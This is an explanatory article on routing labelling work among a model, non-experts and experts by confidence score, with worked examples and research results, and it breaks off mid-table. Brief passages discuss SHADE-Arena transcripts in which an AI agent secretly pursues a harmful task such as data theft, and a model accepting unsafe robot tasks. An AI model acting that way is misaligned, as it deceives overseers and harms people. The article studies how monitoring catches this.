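# Routing items among models, assisted raters and experts by confidence

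## What does it mean to route items by confidence?

Routing by confidence divides a large labelling job between a machine-learning model and people. The model gives every item a label and a number meant to track how likely the label is to be right. Items with a low number go to a person, and the rest keep the model's label without anyone seeing them. The idea began in character recognition in the 1950s, and AI developers now apply it to judging what AI systems write. In a three-level version, the model takes the items it is confident about, people without specialist training take the uncertain ones with some help from AI, and experts take the hardest.

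### Three sentences and two cut-offs

Suppose a developer has 2,000 sentences written by a chatbot and wants to know which contain factual errors. Each sentence is an item, meaning one thing to label, and the possible labels are "accurate" and "inaccurate". In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) describe a similar task they ran at Google DeepMind on 1,918 sentences from the Gemini chatbot's answers to real users. Most of the numbers below are based on theirs.

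Their model checked each sentence much as a human fact-checker would, by splitting it into separate claims, searching the web, picking out verbatim quotes, reasoning about each claim and giving a verdict. The researchers ran it 50 times on every sentence and discarded runs with a faulty format, which left about 33 on average. They took the most common verdict as the model's label, and the confidence score was the share of the remaining runs that agreed with it. With two possible verdicts, the lowest possible score is 0.5, which means the runs split evenly.

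The first sentence is "Strawberries are a good source of vitamin C." The model finds that an adult needs 40 mg a day and that 100 g of strawberries contains 58.8 mg. Its confidence score is 0.95. The developer has set a cut-off of 0.62, above which the model's label is final, so this item is kept without human review.

The second comes from an answer about why some lakes are green: "These elements act as fertilizers for algae." A checker first has to work out from the preceding text that "these elements" are phosphorus and nitrogen. Suppose 19 of 33 runs come out "accurate", a score of 0.58. The sentence is then a referred item and goes to an assisted non-expert, a rater without specialist training who sees material the model has produced. Here she sees the search results and quotes but not the model's verdict. She reads two of the quotes and marks the sentence accurate.

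The third reads "It was the first lighthouse in the country to run on electricity." The runs split 17 to 16, a score of 0.52. A second cut-off, at 0.54, sends anything this close to a coin toss straight to an expert, here a trained fact-checker. She finds that some sources count a short trial at an earlier lighthouse and others count only permanent service, and she marks the sentence inaccurate. (The lighthouse is fictional, and so are the scores for the second and third sentences.)

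A label counts as right if it matches the gold label, the reference answer the developer uses to score every rater. Jain and colleagues had three raters with special training in fact-verification judge each sentence, and used the majority verdict as the gold label. In practice, a developer would have gold labels for a sample at most, since having them for all 2,000 sentences would make further labeling unnecessary.

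Here is how the whole set might come out:

| Who settles the label | Model's confidence score | Items | Wrong against the gold label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model (kept items) | above 0.62 | 1,700 | 130 |
| Assisted non-expert | above 0.54, up to 0.62 | 240 | 60 |
| Expert | 0.54 or below | 60 | 3 |
| All | | 2,000 | 193 |

Coverage is the share of all items that the model keeps, here 1,700 out of 2,000, or 85%. The kept-item error rate is the share of those items that the model labels wrongly, here 130 out of 1,700, or 7.6%. Higher coverage usually comes with a higher error rate, because raising the cut-off leaves the model with fewer items and, if its scores are informative, a smaller proportion of mistakes among them.

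The top row follows from Jain and colleagues' results. Their model was right on 87.7% of all sentences but on only 60.5% of the 280 that scored 0.62 or lower. Subtracting the errors on those 280 from the total leaves roughly 125 errors among the 1,638 sentences above the cut-off, which is the same 7.6%. The middle row uses their finding that a single non-expert who could see the model's search results and quotes was right about 75% of the time on the referred sentences. The bottom row is an assumption, because their system had no expert level. Trained raters produced the gold labels and another trained group wrote the demonstrations the model learned from, but neither group took referred sentences. The researchers also chose 0.62 because it worked well on these same sentences, so their results slightly overstate the method's accuracy.

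The error rate of the whole set is then a weighted average of the three levels' error rates, which comes to 193 out of 2,000, or a little under 10%. The model alone would have got about 12% wrong.

### Why developers want this

AI developers buy human judgements in large numbers. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, the standard method for shaping a chatbot's behaviour, people compare or grade the model's answers and the developer trains the model on their verdicts. Developers also use human verdicts to test finished systems. But the answers keep getting longer and more technical, and the supply of people who can judge them is not growing to match. In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, which sets out Google DeepMind's safety strategy, Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) expect supervision to get harder as systems become more capable relative to their overseers. For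 sufficiently powerful systems, they plan to use AI for part of the overseeing.

The cheap alternative to experts used to be a crowd of ordinary raters. On many tasks a model now beats them. In Jain and colleagues' first experiment single raters from the recruitment platform Prolific were right on 75.1% of sentences, and the majority vote of five or so raters on 80.6%, against the model's 87.7%. These are not recent systems: the sentences date from late 2023 and early 2024, and the model was a fine-tuned Gemini 1.5 Pro. (The people improved as well. In a later wave, with more practice behind them, single raters reached 82.7%.)

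People can still add accuracy when a model is better overall, because their errors fall on different items. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026) uses 3,957 items from eight datasets on subjects such as deceptive behaviour by AI systems, unsafe plans by AI agents and social bias. To keep the material hard, it includes only datasets on which a screening model scored below 70%. Claude Sonnet was right on 65.3% of items and committees of three unassisted people on 62.5%. The people were right and the model wrong on 12.7% of items, and the reverse was true on 15.5%. A perfect router that always picked the right source when either had the answer would have reached 78.0%.

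That 78% is an upper limit, and the achievable figure is probably lower. People who guess on a two-way question are right half the time, so some of the 12.7% must be luck, which no router could predict. The routers that Shi and colleagues built did no better on average than using whichever of the two sources was more accurate. Routing gave a modest gain on the easier mix of sentences in Jain and colleagues' set, from 87.7% to 89.3%, with unassisted people taking the referred items.

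### Where the idea comes from

Chow (1957) studied machines that read printed characters. Such a machine can read a character correctly, misread it, or reject it and leave it for someone else. Chow treated the machine's design as a problem in statistical decision theory, with a weight on each outcome. To reconstruct the logic, suppose a mistake has a penalty of *e*, a rejection has a penalty of *r*, and a correct reading has none. If the machine is right with probability *p*, answering has an average penalty of (1 − *p*) × *e*, so the machine should reject the character whenever that is more than *r*. If the penalty for a mistake is ten times the penalty for a rejection, the machine should reject a character when *p* is below 0.9.

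Chow's later paper, *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970), gave the general relation between the error rate and the rejection rate under the best possible rule. A designer can therefore work out the error rate from the rejections alone. If the probabilities are true, about one in five of the characters newly rejected as the cut-off moves from 0.80 to 0.81 would have been misread. Adding up the expected misreadings for every such step above a given cut-off gives the errors left at that cut-off, without anyone checking the readings. This is useful when nobody looks at the accepted items, but it needs true probabilities. Chow took the statistics of the characters and the noise as given, whereas a language model's confidence score comes with no guarantee that it is a true probability.

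That gap became important with neural networks. In *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks*, Geifman and El-Yaniv (2017) dropped the requirement that scores be probabilities and required only that they rank items sensibly. Their selective classifier combines an ordinary classifier with a selection function, which keeps the classifier's answer if the score reaches a cut-off and otherwise replaces it with "don't know". Coverage in the sense used above comes from this line of work, as does the kept-item error rate, which it calls "selective risk". The method also doesn't use costs, which are hard to set for events such as an autopilot handing back control. Instead, the user chooses an acceptable error rate, and the method uses a labelled sample to find a cut-off that should meet it with high probability.

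On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, their network misclassified about 6.5% of all test images. With a target error rate of 1%, it answered on 79% of the images and got 0.9% of those wrong. With a target of 5%, it answered on 96%. Much of the network's error was therefore concentrated in a small, identifiable share of the images, a pattern that systems routing by confidence aim to use.

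Neither Chow nor Geifman and El-Yaniv considered who handles the rejected cases. Chow gave rejection a penalty that did not depend on who took the case, and Geifman and El-Yaniv gave it none. In *Predict Responsibly*, Madras, Pitassi and Zemel (2017) objected that someone still has to decide those cases, and that this person is better at some than at others. Their example is a model that detects melanoma but does poorly on the non-pigmented kind. Under a rejection rule, it should pass those cases to the doctor. But if the doctor is even worse at them, the model should answer despite its uncertainty. There may also be other illnesses that it should hand over even when it is fairly confident, because the doctor knows them well.

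Mathematically, the two methods differ in one term. Both add up a loss over all items, and both count the model's own loss on the items it answers. For each item the model passes on, rejection learning adds a constant, while learning to defer, as Madras and colleagues named their method, adds the loss the person would incur on that item. If the person is equally good at every item, the two methods coincide, so Chow's reject option is a special case of learning to defer. The worked example with the 2,000 sentences does not use learning to defer. Its cut-offs depend only on the model's score, and they rely on the untested assumption that a person will do better on the sentences that are hard for the model.

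### Routing, assistance and averaging

There are three ways to combine a model's judgement with a person's, and researchers don't always keep them apart.

In routing, each item gets its label from a single source. The strawberry sentence gets the model's label and the lighthouse sentence gets the expert's. In assistance, a person chooses the label after seeing something the model has produced. In averaging, several sources label the same item, and a vote or a mean determines the final label. Jain and colleagues group routing and averaging together as "hybridisation" and treat assistance separately. Shi and colleagues distinguish assistance from hybridisation by timing, with assistance coming before the person has judged the item and hybridisation after.

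Averaging, assistance and routing differ mostly in cost. Averaging a model's answers with people's can improve accuracy, but it saves nothing because people must still be paid for every item. Assistance also keeps a person on every item, though perhaps a faster or cheaper one. Only routing lets some items go without a person, and some rules that look like routing don't do this because they need both answers first. For example, Shi and colleagues tested a rule that compares the model's confidence with the person's and takes the answer with the higher score. This may improve accuracy, but the person has already done the work.

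*Combining Large Language Models and Crowdsourcing for Hybrid Human-AI Misinformation Detection* (La Barbera, Roitero and Mizzaro, 2024) compared means, medians and votes with its own combination strategies, such as "Model First" and "Worker First", on statements from the fact-checking site PolitiFact. The best method varied with how fine a truthfulness scale the raters used. With only 120 statements, the results are weak evidence for a general ranking.

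The three-level design combines routing, which decides which level an item goes to, with assistance, which happens at the middle level. Averaging can also be added within a level. When Jain and colleagues collected several ratings from assisted non-experts on each referred sentence and took the majority, accuracy on those sentences rose from 75.1% to 84.5%. The same improvement would cut the 60 errors in the middle row of the table above to a little under 40, but it would take several times as many ratings.

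Fact-checkers independently reached a similar design. The review *Studying Fake News Spreading, Polarisation Dynamics, and Manipulation by Bots* (2021) describes one system, by Shabani and Sokhn, in which an algorithm analyses a news item and decides whether to ask a crowd of non-experts, and another, by Kim and colleagues, in which signals from a crowd determine which items go to experts. Together, the two would form a chain of model, crowd and expert. La Barbera, Roitero and Mizzaro (2023), in *Combining human intelligence and machine learning for fact-checking*, proposed a framework with the same three components, but it is a position paper that offers a starting point for research and reports no measurements.

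Such a developer would want to know how much the arrangement saves and which errors go unnoticed. In the example, people look at 300 sentences when they might have looked at 2,000, and experts look at only 60, but someone also had to pay for the gold labels used to choose the cut-offs. Of the 193 wrong labels that remain, 130 are on sentences the model kept, which no step in the process prompts anyone to check.

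## Where does the confidence score come from, and how good is it?

A language model's text doesn't come with a confidence score, so the developer has to build one. Different methods can give quite different scores for the same item. Suppose the model labels the earlier sentence about algae "accurate".

### How developers build the score

The most direct source is the probability that a language model computes, at each step, for every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. If the developer asks for a one-word verdict, the probability of that word can serve as the score. Suppose "accurate" gets 0.61, "inaccurate" gets 0.34 and irrelevant tokens get the remaining 0.05. Leaving out the irrelevant tokens gives "accurate" a score of 0.61 / 0.95, or 0.64. This adds almost no computation, but the developer needs access to the probabilities. Ibrahim and Zaki (2026), in *Evaluating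 Decision Models for Text Annotation in Computational Social Science*, ran 19 language models through a commercial interface, and none returned usable token probabilities. They were mainly testing Jev, which TypeSafe sells as a "decision model". Jev takes a question with a fixed list of labels and returns a label, a probability for every label and a confidence score, without writing any text.

A developer can also ask the model for its confidence, a method that can be used with any chatbot. Ibrahim and Zaki added one line to each prompt requesting a confidence from 0 to 100, and on their pilot tasks this barely changed the models' accuracy. But the percentage is generated text like the rest of the answer, and nothing ensures that it matches how often the model is right. Some models also don't supply it reliably. DeepSeek V3.2 gave no number on 55% of items.

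Another option is to use the share of repeated runs that agree. Jain and colleagues did this, and the algae sentence scored 0.58. With only five runs and two possible labels, the score can only be 0.6, 0.8 or 1. When answers are free text, the developer has to group those that mean the same thing before counting. A variant called entropy uses the whole spread of answers, so a 3–1–1 split counts as more uncertain than a 3–2 split even though the top answer has three votes in both. All of these scores measure how consistent the model is, so it can look confident when it repeats the same mistake.

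Asking a different model guards against that to some extent, but models often fail on the same items, so a second model's agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. Shi and colleagues found a correlation of 0.60 between Claude Sonnet being right and Gemini being right, compared with 0.41 between a model and a committee of three people.

The remaining methods use the model's internals, so they need access to its weights. Shi and colleagues tried several on Qwen 3.5 9B, whose weights are public. One was a probe, a small classifier trained on answers already marked right or wrong. It takes the numbers that make up the model's internal state at the last token of the answer, halfway through the network, and outputs a probability that the answer is right. They also trained a "head", a small output layer, together with a few weights added inside the model, while keeping the original weights fixed.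 Its input is the question, the model's reasoning and the final answer. These methods need gold labels for training, and the head's training set had 348 answered items.

### Calibration and discrimination

Calling a confidence score good could mean that it is calibrated, meaning that answers scored 0.8 are right 80% of the time, or that it discriminates, meaning that right answers score higher than wrong ones.

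The usual measure of calibration is expected calibration error, or ECE. The analyst sorts items into bins by score, often 15 bins of equal width. In each bin *b* she takes the gap between the average score and the share of right answers, and then she averages the gaps, weighting each bin by how many of the *N* items it holds:

ECE = Σ (*n*_b / *N*) × |accuracy in *b* − average score in *b*|

A calibration error of zero is perfect. AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) measures discrimination. It is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one, with a tie counting as half. Random scores give an AUROC of 0.5.

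Here are ten made-up items, of which the model labels seven correctly, with three different scores for the same labels.

| Item | Model's label | Flat score | Inflated score | Agreement of five runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | right | 0.70 | 0.99 | 1.0 |
| 2 | right | 0.70 | 0.99 | 1.0 |
| 3 | right | 0.70 | 0.99 | 1.0 |
| 4 | right | 0.70 | 0.99 | 1.0 |
| 5 | right | 0.70 | 0.99 | 0.8 |
| 6 | right | 0.70 | 0.99 | 0.8 |
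| 7 | right | 0.70 | 0.99 | 0.6 |
| 8 | wrong | 0.70 | 0.95 | 1.0 |
| 9 | wrong | 0.70 | 0.95 | 0.6 |
| 10 | wrong | 0.70 | 0.95 | 0.6 |
| ECE | | 0 | 0.28 | 0.22 |
| AUROC | | 0.5 | 1 | 0.71 |

The flat score is perfectly calibrated, since 70% of the items scored 0.70 are right, but it is useless for routing because any cut-off either keeps all ten items with the model or refers all ten. The inflated score is very poorly calibrated, averaging 0.98 for a model that is right 70% of the time, but a cut-off at 0.97 refers exactly the three errors.

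The agreement score is more like what developers get in practice. Pairing each of the 7 right answers with each of the 3 wrong ones makes 21 pairs, and the right answer scores higher in 15 of them, counting ties as halves, which gives 0.71. A cut-off at 0.7 refers items 7, 9 and 10, which catches two errors and wastes one referral. It misses item 8 because all five runs made the same mistake. That item has the same score as four items the model got right, and the developer would have to refer every item to catch it.

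Something close to the flat score turns up in practice. One of the decision models that Ibrahim and Zaki tested, a small open one with 0.6 billion parameters, had a median ECE of 0.128 across tasks, which beats Jev's 0.157. They nonetheless concluded that its scores had almost no ranking value. Their evidence was the area under a curve that plots accuracy on the kept items against coverage, 0.505 for the small model and 0.775 for Jev. (That area also shrinks when a model is simply less accurate, as this one was, so it isn't a pure measure of ranking.)

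### What rescaling can repair

Bad calibration is fairly easy to fix. The developer takes a sample of items with gold labels, fits a curve that maps each raw score to how often answers with that score were right, and applies the curve to new items. Platt scaling fits an S-shaped curve, and isotonic regression fits a step function that never decreases. In the ten-item example, a curve that maps 0.99 to 1 and 0.95 to 0 would make the inflated score perfect.

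A rising curve keeps the items in the same order, though, so it can't improve the ranking. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026), the best raw score had an AUROC of 0.804, and three of the four kinds of rescaling left it unchanged. Isotonic regression raised it slightly to 0.809, which can happen because its step-shaped curve merges neighbouring scores into ties. The ECE fell from 0.063 to 0.034. If every item has the same raw score, rescaling can't separate them.

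Shi and colleagues found the same thing on a larger scale. They fitted one rescaling curve for each score on training items from all their datasets together, and ECE over the pooled test items dropped to between 0.04 and 0.09, but within individual datasets it stayed at 0.14 to 0.18. For example, if answers scored 0.7 are right 90% of the time in one dataset and 50% of the time in another of the same size, they are right 70% of the time overall, so the score looks perfectly calibrated on the pooled items but is off by 20 points in each dataset. A developer with only one kind of item to label gets the within-dataset error.

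Rescaling also tends to make scores look alike. In another of their comparisons, the ECE of six scores ranged from 0.125 for a probe to 0.629 for entropy before rescaling, and from 0.016 to 0.072 afterwards. (Entropy is high when the model is unsure, so reading it as the probability of being right gets the direction backwards.) The six Brier scores were all between 0.184 and 0.198. The Brier score is the average squared gap between the score and the outcome, so it reflects ranking as well as calibration. The low ECE figures mostly reflect a well-fitted curve, so they are a poor basis for choosing among the scores.

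### How well the scores rank

When Shi and colleagues asked the models to give their confidence as a percentage, the AUROC for separating right answers from wrong ones was 0.73 for Sonnet and 0.68 for Gemini. In more than a quarter of pairs of one right and one wrong answer from Sonnet, the wrong answer had equal or higher confidence. Agreement among three human raters was a weaker predictor of whether the raters were right, with an AUROC of 0.64.

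Even 0.73 may be generous, since the items came from seven datasets of different difficulty. Suppose that a model is right on 90% of one dataset and 40% of another, with 100 items in each, and that its score is 0.9 for everything in the easy set and 0.4 for everything in the hard set. The pooled AUROC is about 0.77, although the score can't tell a right answer from a wrong one inside either dataset. All it does is recognise which dataset the item came from. For their comparison of a trained head with repeated sampling, Shi and colleagues therefore computed AUROC inside each dataset and averaged the results. The model was Qwen 3.5 9B, and the test items were ones that Xu and colleagues had assembled:

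| Score | Knowledge items | Safety items | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained head | 0.738 | 0.730 | 0.728 |
| Trained head, without the model's reasoning | 0.605 | 0.707 | 0.588 |
| Agreement of five runs | 0.746 | 0.616 | 0.698 |
| Ceiling | 0.895 | 0.848 | 0.860 |

The ceiling comes from a score that no real system could have, which is how often the model got the same item right in its other four runs. The two real scores, agreement and the trained head, both recover roughly half of the distance between chance and the ceiling, and the overall gap between them is within the margin of error. The head is clearly ahead on the safety items. These include SHADE-Arena, a set of transcripts in which an AI agent does an ordinary job and may also be pursuing a hidden harmful one, and the model has to judge whether the agent's behaviour is suspicious. Qwen gave the same answer in all five runs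 on 62% of the transcripts, so agreement could not rank those transcripts against each other and reached only 0.560. The head reached 0.665, still far short of the 0.900 ceiling, and it needs one run where agreement needs five. This is item 8 from the table above, and a trained head is the only score in the comparison that helps much with it.

Xu and colleagues made the broadest comparison, computing 39 confidence scores for GPT-5-mini, 19 raw and 20 rescaled. They ran the model 20 times per item and asked it for a percentage each time, so they could combine methods. The scores included the average stated percentage, the share of runs that agreed, entropy, and agreement multiplied by stated percentage. The best was a single confidence figure for the majority answer after isotonic regression, with the AUROC of 0.809 mentioned earlier. Scores based on how much the answers varied reached only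 about 0.69 to 0.73.

I wouldn't lean on the exact order.

The single figure was available for 1,586 items, but most of the other scores were available for only 191, and the paper doesn't make clear whether all 39 scores were tested on the same items. The 191 also appear to be the items on which the model was least confident. If so, they don't represent a typical workload.

The scores did much worse on deception. Across 306 transcripts from three datasets, including SHADE-Arena, they all came out at about 0.50, with the best at 0.523. The model's label was right on 76.8% of these items, but its confidence carried no information about which ones. Xu and colleagues point out that this is a different problem from bad calibration, because rescaling can't help when the scores don't rank correct labels above incorrect ones.

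Two things weaken that result a little. Only 30 of the 306 transcripts had the 20 separate runs, so the finding for agreement-based scores rests on very few items. The labels are also questionable, because SHADE-Arena counted a transcript as deceptive only if the agent's hidden task succeeded. A model that confidently flags a failed sabotage attempt is therefore marked as confidently wrong. Shi and colleagues, who used the same dataset, found a transcript that the model called suspicious and the gold label did not, though it did contain the data theft the model described. It is unknown how many of the confident errors are like this.

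### A pass mark set in advance

Most of these comparisons rank scores against each other. Ibrahim and Zaki instead tested whether one score was good enough to act on, and registered the pass mark before running the main analysis. They used 18 social science labelling tasks, such as detecting stance, humour or misinformation in text, with three as pilots and 15 for the results. To pass, on the median task, items that Jev gave a confidence of 0.9 or more had to be labelled correctly at least 85% of the time and make up at least 15% of all items.

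Jev passed on coverage but failed on accuracy. Confident items made up 37.6% of the median task, and 81.5% of them were right. The margin of error on that accuracy is 69.1% to 89.7%, so the median alone doesn't rule out a pass on accuracy.

The variation between tasks is more worrying than the median. Accuracy on the confident items was 97.5% for figurative language but 61.1% for predicting whether a conversation would turn toxic. Only six of the 14 tasks that had any confident items reached 85%. The worst was a task about empathy in peer-support conversations, where Jev gave 78% of the items a confidence of 0.9 or more. Its accuracy on those items was 38.3%, barely higher than the 37.1% it got on the whole task.

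All 22 models in the main comparison scored below the random baseline on empathy, as measured by macro-F1, an accuracy measure that gives every label equal weight. An older model trained on labelled examples of the task had done far better. Plausibly, the people who wrote the labels meant something by "empathy" that the instructions didn't get across. If so, Jev's confidence may have been reasonable for the question as written but not for the one the researchers meant to ask.

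Ibrahim and Zaki would not keep confident labels unconditionally, because Jev's confidence scores were not low on the tasks where it did worst. Intuition was also unreliable, since they had expected calibration to be unusually poor on Indian English dialect, but it was the best-calibrated task, with an ECE of 0.063. They recommend collecting a small set of gold labels for each new kind of item before trusting a cut-off.

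Not every confidence score fails as Jev's did. By the reported medians, the stated percentages of four language models, including Claude Opus 5 and Claude Fable 5.1, would have met both conditions. Opus 5's median accuracy on its confident items was 86.2%, and its median coverage was 25.9%. Despite chatbots' reputation for overstating their confidence, the strongest of them did better on these tasks than Jev, which was built to supply confidence scores. But because these are medians, the models' scores could still fail on an individual task, as happened with the empathy task.

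### When the person and the model disagree

All the AUROC figures so far cover whole sets of items. For accuracy, only some of the items matter. If the person and the model are both right, or both wrong, it makes no difference to accuracy whose label the system uses. Routing changes the result only where one is right and the other wrong, and Shi and colleagues write the gain over the model alone as a subtraction:

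gain = (share of items sent to people that people get right and the model gets wrong) − (share sent to people that people get wrong and the model gets right)

In their data, only the people were right on 12.7% of items, and only Sonnet was right on 15.5%. If a score ranks these items no better than chance, sending half of them to people fixes errors on 6.35% of all items and introduces errors on 7.75%, which lowers accuracy by 1.4 points compared with using Sonnet alone. Sending all of them lowers it by 2.8 points. Routing by such a score mixes the two sources in some proportion, so the accuracy of the mixture falls between theirs.

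A confidence score can have a respectable AUROC over the whole set without helping the system pick between two conflicting answers. This would happen if the score were high on easy items that everyone gets right and low on hard ones that everyone gets wrong. Such a score would still save money by showing which items the model can safely keep, but it would not make the labels more accurate.

There is some evidence that scores fail in this way. *AI, Take the Wheel* (Gor, Sung and colleagues, 2026) reports on a trivia tournament with 23 experienced players and 16 AI agents built by different entrants. In part of each game, a team gave its own answer, saw the answers of two agents with confidence scores and explanations, and then settled on a final answer. When the people and the agents disagreed, the agents' confidence was close to chance at predicting who was right. In one round, the question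 came down to which element lies midway between boron and fluorine. The team correctly guessed nitrogen. One agent answered carbon with 93% confidence, and the other answered nitrogen with 87%.

One of the study's authors also watched the recordings and noted what teams relied on when they revised an answer. Decisions that followed the confidence scores were right 52.3% of the time, and decisions that followed agreement between the two agents were right 100% of the time. Both figures call for caution. Teams relied on the scores in only 2.2% of decisions, so the 52.3% is based on few cases. The 100% is hard to reconcile with the study's finding that teams dropped a correct answer more than 10% of the time when both agents agreed on a wrong one. The questions were also written to make AI systems fail, and the agents ran on older models such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Each entrant set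 up confidence in their own way, so 93% from one agent may not mean the same as 93% from another.

Shi and colleagues found a related problem in newer models. They looked at items where at most three of a model's five runs agreed, which a router would normally refer. On questions about cultural knowledge, people were right and Sonnet wrong on 33 of these items, while Sonnet was right and people wrong on 17. On reasoning puzzles, only the people were right on 11 items and only Sonnet on 17. Madras and colleagues warned about this situation, in which a low score doesn't indicate that the person will do better.

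High scores also caused errors. In one of their datasets, the labels record whether a household robot should carry out a task or refuse it. On 39 unsafe tasks, the people correctly chose to refuse, but Sonnet chose to accept in all five runs. The rule that compared the two confidence scores settled ties in the model's favour, so it kept the wrong label every time.

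## Where should the cut-offs be set?

Jain and colleagues' cut-off of 0.62 suited their sentences and raters. A developer with other raters, or with more to lose from a wrong label, needs a different cut-off. She can assign a cost to each wrong label and choose the cut-offs with the lowest total cost, or she can set a maximum share of wrong labels and choose the cheapest cut-offs that stay within it.

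### Putting a price on a mistake

Suppose a wrong label costs the developer *L*, a person charges *c* to label an item, and that person is right with probability *q*. The model has already labelled the item and is right with probability *p*. Keeping the model's label has an expected cost of (1 − *p*) × *L*. Referring the item costs *c*, and the person may still be wrong, so the expected cost is *c* + (1 − *q*) × *L*. Keeping is at least as cheap when

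(1 − *p*) × *L* ≤ *c* + (1 − *q*) × *L*

Dividing by *L* and rearranging gives the break-even rule:

keep the item if *p* ≥ *q* − *c*/*L*

The term *c*/*L* is the cost of a label divided by the cost of a mistake. If a label costs $1 and a mistake costs $20, *c*/*L* is 0.05, so referring an item to a person is worthwhile only when the person is more than 5 percentage points more likely than the model to be right.

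Chow's rule is the case *q* = 1, where the person never errs and the cut-off is 1 − *c*/*L*. If a mistake costs ten times as much as a label, the cut-off is 0.90, as before. If the person is right only 80% of the time, the same prices give 0.70. A developer who used Chow's cut-off with such raters would also pay for a label on every item with model confidence between 0.70 and 0.90, and above 0.80 the raters' labels would be less accurate than the model's.

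The rule needs *p* to be a true probability, so a raw confidence score has to go through the rescaling described earlier. The rule also applies to each item separately, so averages can mislead. On the sentences that Jain and colleagues' model referred, a single assisted non-expert was right about 75% of the time, some 14.5 points more often than the model, so referring the whole batch is worthwhile if a mistake costs more than about seven ratings. But if the model were right on 70% of the sentences just under the cut-off and on far fewer of the lowest-scoring ones, referring those just under the cut-off would gain only 5 points and would be worthwhile only if a mistake cost more than 20 ratings. The developer should lower the cut-off until the items just under it are worth the cost of referring them.

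### An example with three levels

Suppose a wrong label costs a developer $20. The model is free, a non-expert charges $1 and is right 80% of the time, and an expert charges $6 and is right 97% of the time. The expected cost of a label is $1 + 0.20 × $20 = $5.00 from the non-expert and $6 + 0.03 × $20 = $6.60 from the expert. The break-even rule puts the model's cut-off at 0.80 − 1/20 = 0.75, where the model's label also has an expected cost of 0.25 × $20 = $5.00.

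With these numbers, there is no lower cut-off, under 0.75, at which the expert should take over from the non-expert. The non-expert costs $5.00 per item and the expert $6.60, whatever the model's score. The expert becomes cheaper only where the non-expert's accuracy falls below 0.72, because at that accuracy the non-expert also costs $1 + 0.28 × $20 = $6.60.

The table compares this non-expert with one who struggles on the same items as the model. The accuracies of the struggling non-expert are invented.

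| Model's chance of being right | Model keeps the item | Non-expert, right 80% everywhere | Non-expert who struggles where the model does | Expert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | $1.00 | $5.00 | $3.00 (right 90%) | $6.60 |
| 0.80 | $4.00 | $5.00 | $4.20 (right 84%) | $6.60 |
| 0.65 | $7.00 | $5.00 | $5.80 (right 76%) | $6.60 |
| 0.55 | $9.00 | $5.00 | $7.40 (right 68%) | $6.60 |

With the struggling non-expert, the model is the cheapest choice in the top two rows, the non-expert at 0.65 and the expert at 0.55. So a cut-off on the model's confidence can divide items between non-experts and experts only if non-experts also find the low-scoring items harder. The 0.54 cut-off that sent the lighthouse sentence straight to an expert relied on that assumption.

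The example also assumes that the expert is 97% accurate on every item, but experts may struggle on hard items too. The expert charges $5 more than the non-expert, a quarter of the cost of a mistake, so she is worth the extra money only if she is at least 25 percentage points more accurate on that item. If her accuracy falls to 90% on the hardest items, the non-expert's has to fall below 65% before she is worth hiring.

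Shi and colleagues found a correlation of 0.41 between a model and a committee, which is some evidence that people and models find the same items hard. But differences in difficulty between their datasets would produce some of that correlation, and it doesn't show that the model's confidence score picks out the items where people fail. A developer can cheaply check whether it does by having non-experts label a few hundred gold-labelled items and comparing their accuracy on high-scoring and low-scoring items.

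### Fixing the error rate instead

The break-even rule is hard to apply because few developers could say what one wrong label among 100,000 training examples costs them (*L*). Many could say, though, that they want no more than 5% of the labels to be wrong. Choosing a cut-off to meet that tolerance still implies a value for *L*. If a developer pays $6 per label for an expert who never errs and ends up with a cut-off of 0.90, she is acting as if a mistake costs $60, since 1 − 6/60 = 0.90.

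If we choose the loosest cut-off whose error rate is within the tolerance on a random sample of gold-labelled items, the true error rate will exceed the tolerance about half the time, because a sample is as likely to contain too few errors as too many. *Trust or Escalate* (Jung, Brahman and Choi, 2024) tested this method on a task where models judged which of two summaries people would prefer. The target was 90% agreement with the human majority on the pairs the model chose to judge. Over 1,000 random splits of the data, cut-offs chosen this way for GPT-4 met the target 47.5% of the time.

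Their remedy was to accept a cut-off only if the upper confidence bound on its error rate, meaning the highest rate that remains plausible given the sample, is within the limit. They used this rule in cascaded selective evaluation, in which a cheap model (Mistral-7B) judges each pair first. If its confidence is below its cut-off, the pair goes to GPT-3.5, and then to GPT-4 if GPT-3.5's confidence is also too low. If GPT-4's confidence is too low as well, the pair gets no verdict. The cascade met the 90% target in 90.8% of runs and judged 55.7% of the pairs, against 57.7% for GPT-4 with the naive cut-off. Coverage fell as the target rose, from 96.0% of pairs at a target of 70% agreement to 28.9% at 95%.

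*Trust or Escalate* leaves the hard items unlabelled. Candès, Ilyas and Zrnic (2025), in *Probably Approximately Correct Labels*, give them to experts and make a promise about the finished set. The user chooses a tolerated error rate and a failure probability, for example 5% each. The method then promises that, with a probability of at least 95%, no more than 5% of the labels in the set are wrong. ("Probably" refers to the 95% and "approximately correct" to the 5%. PAC is the usual abbreviation.)

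The model first labels every item and gives each a confidence score. The developer then draws *m* items at random and buys expert labels for them. For each possible cut-off she marks a drawn item 1 if the model would keep it and get it wrong, and 0 otherwise. The average of these marks estimates the share of the whole set that would end up with a wrong label, and she adds a margin to it:

upper bound = average + 1.645 × *s* / √*m*

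Here *s* is the standard deviation of the marks, and 1.645 is the multiplier for 95% confidence. (This is the simplest version. Candès and colleagues mostly used a more exact bound that also holds for small samples.) She starts with the strictest cut-off, at which the model keeps nothing, loosens it step by step, and stops just before the bound first goes above 5%. Experts label every item below the cut-off.

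With 500 gold labels, a cut-off passes if the sample has at most 18 kept errors (3.6%). With 2,000, it passes with up to 85 (4.25%). To allow for sampling uncertainty, the developer therefore has to require an observed error rate below the one she would tolerate, and buying more gold labels narrows the gap.

She can try thousands of cut-offs on one sample without weakening the guarantee. Loosening the cut-off can only add errors, so the true error rate passes 5% at a single point. The method fails only if it chooses a cut-off beyond that point, which would require its bound on the error rate to be too low there. That happens at most 5% of the time.

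Candès and colleagues tested the method on three text-labelling tasks with GPT-4o, using the model's stated confidence, and compared it with a fixed rule that keeps every item on which the model states more than 90% confidence:

| Task | GPT-4o alone: wrong | Fixed rule: kept without an expert | Fixed rule: wrong in whole set | PAC labels: kept without an expert | PAC labels: wrong in whole set |
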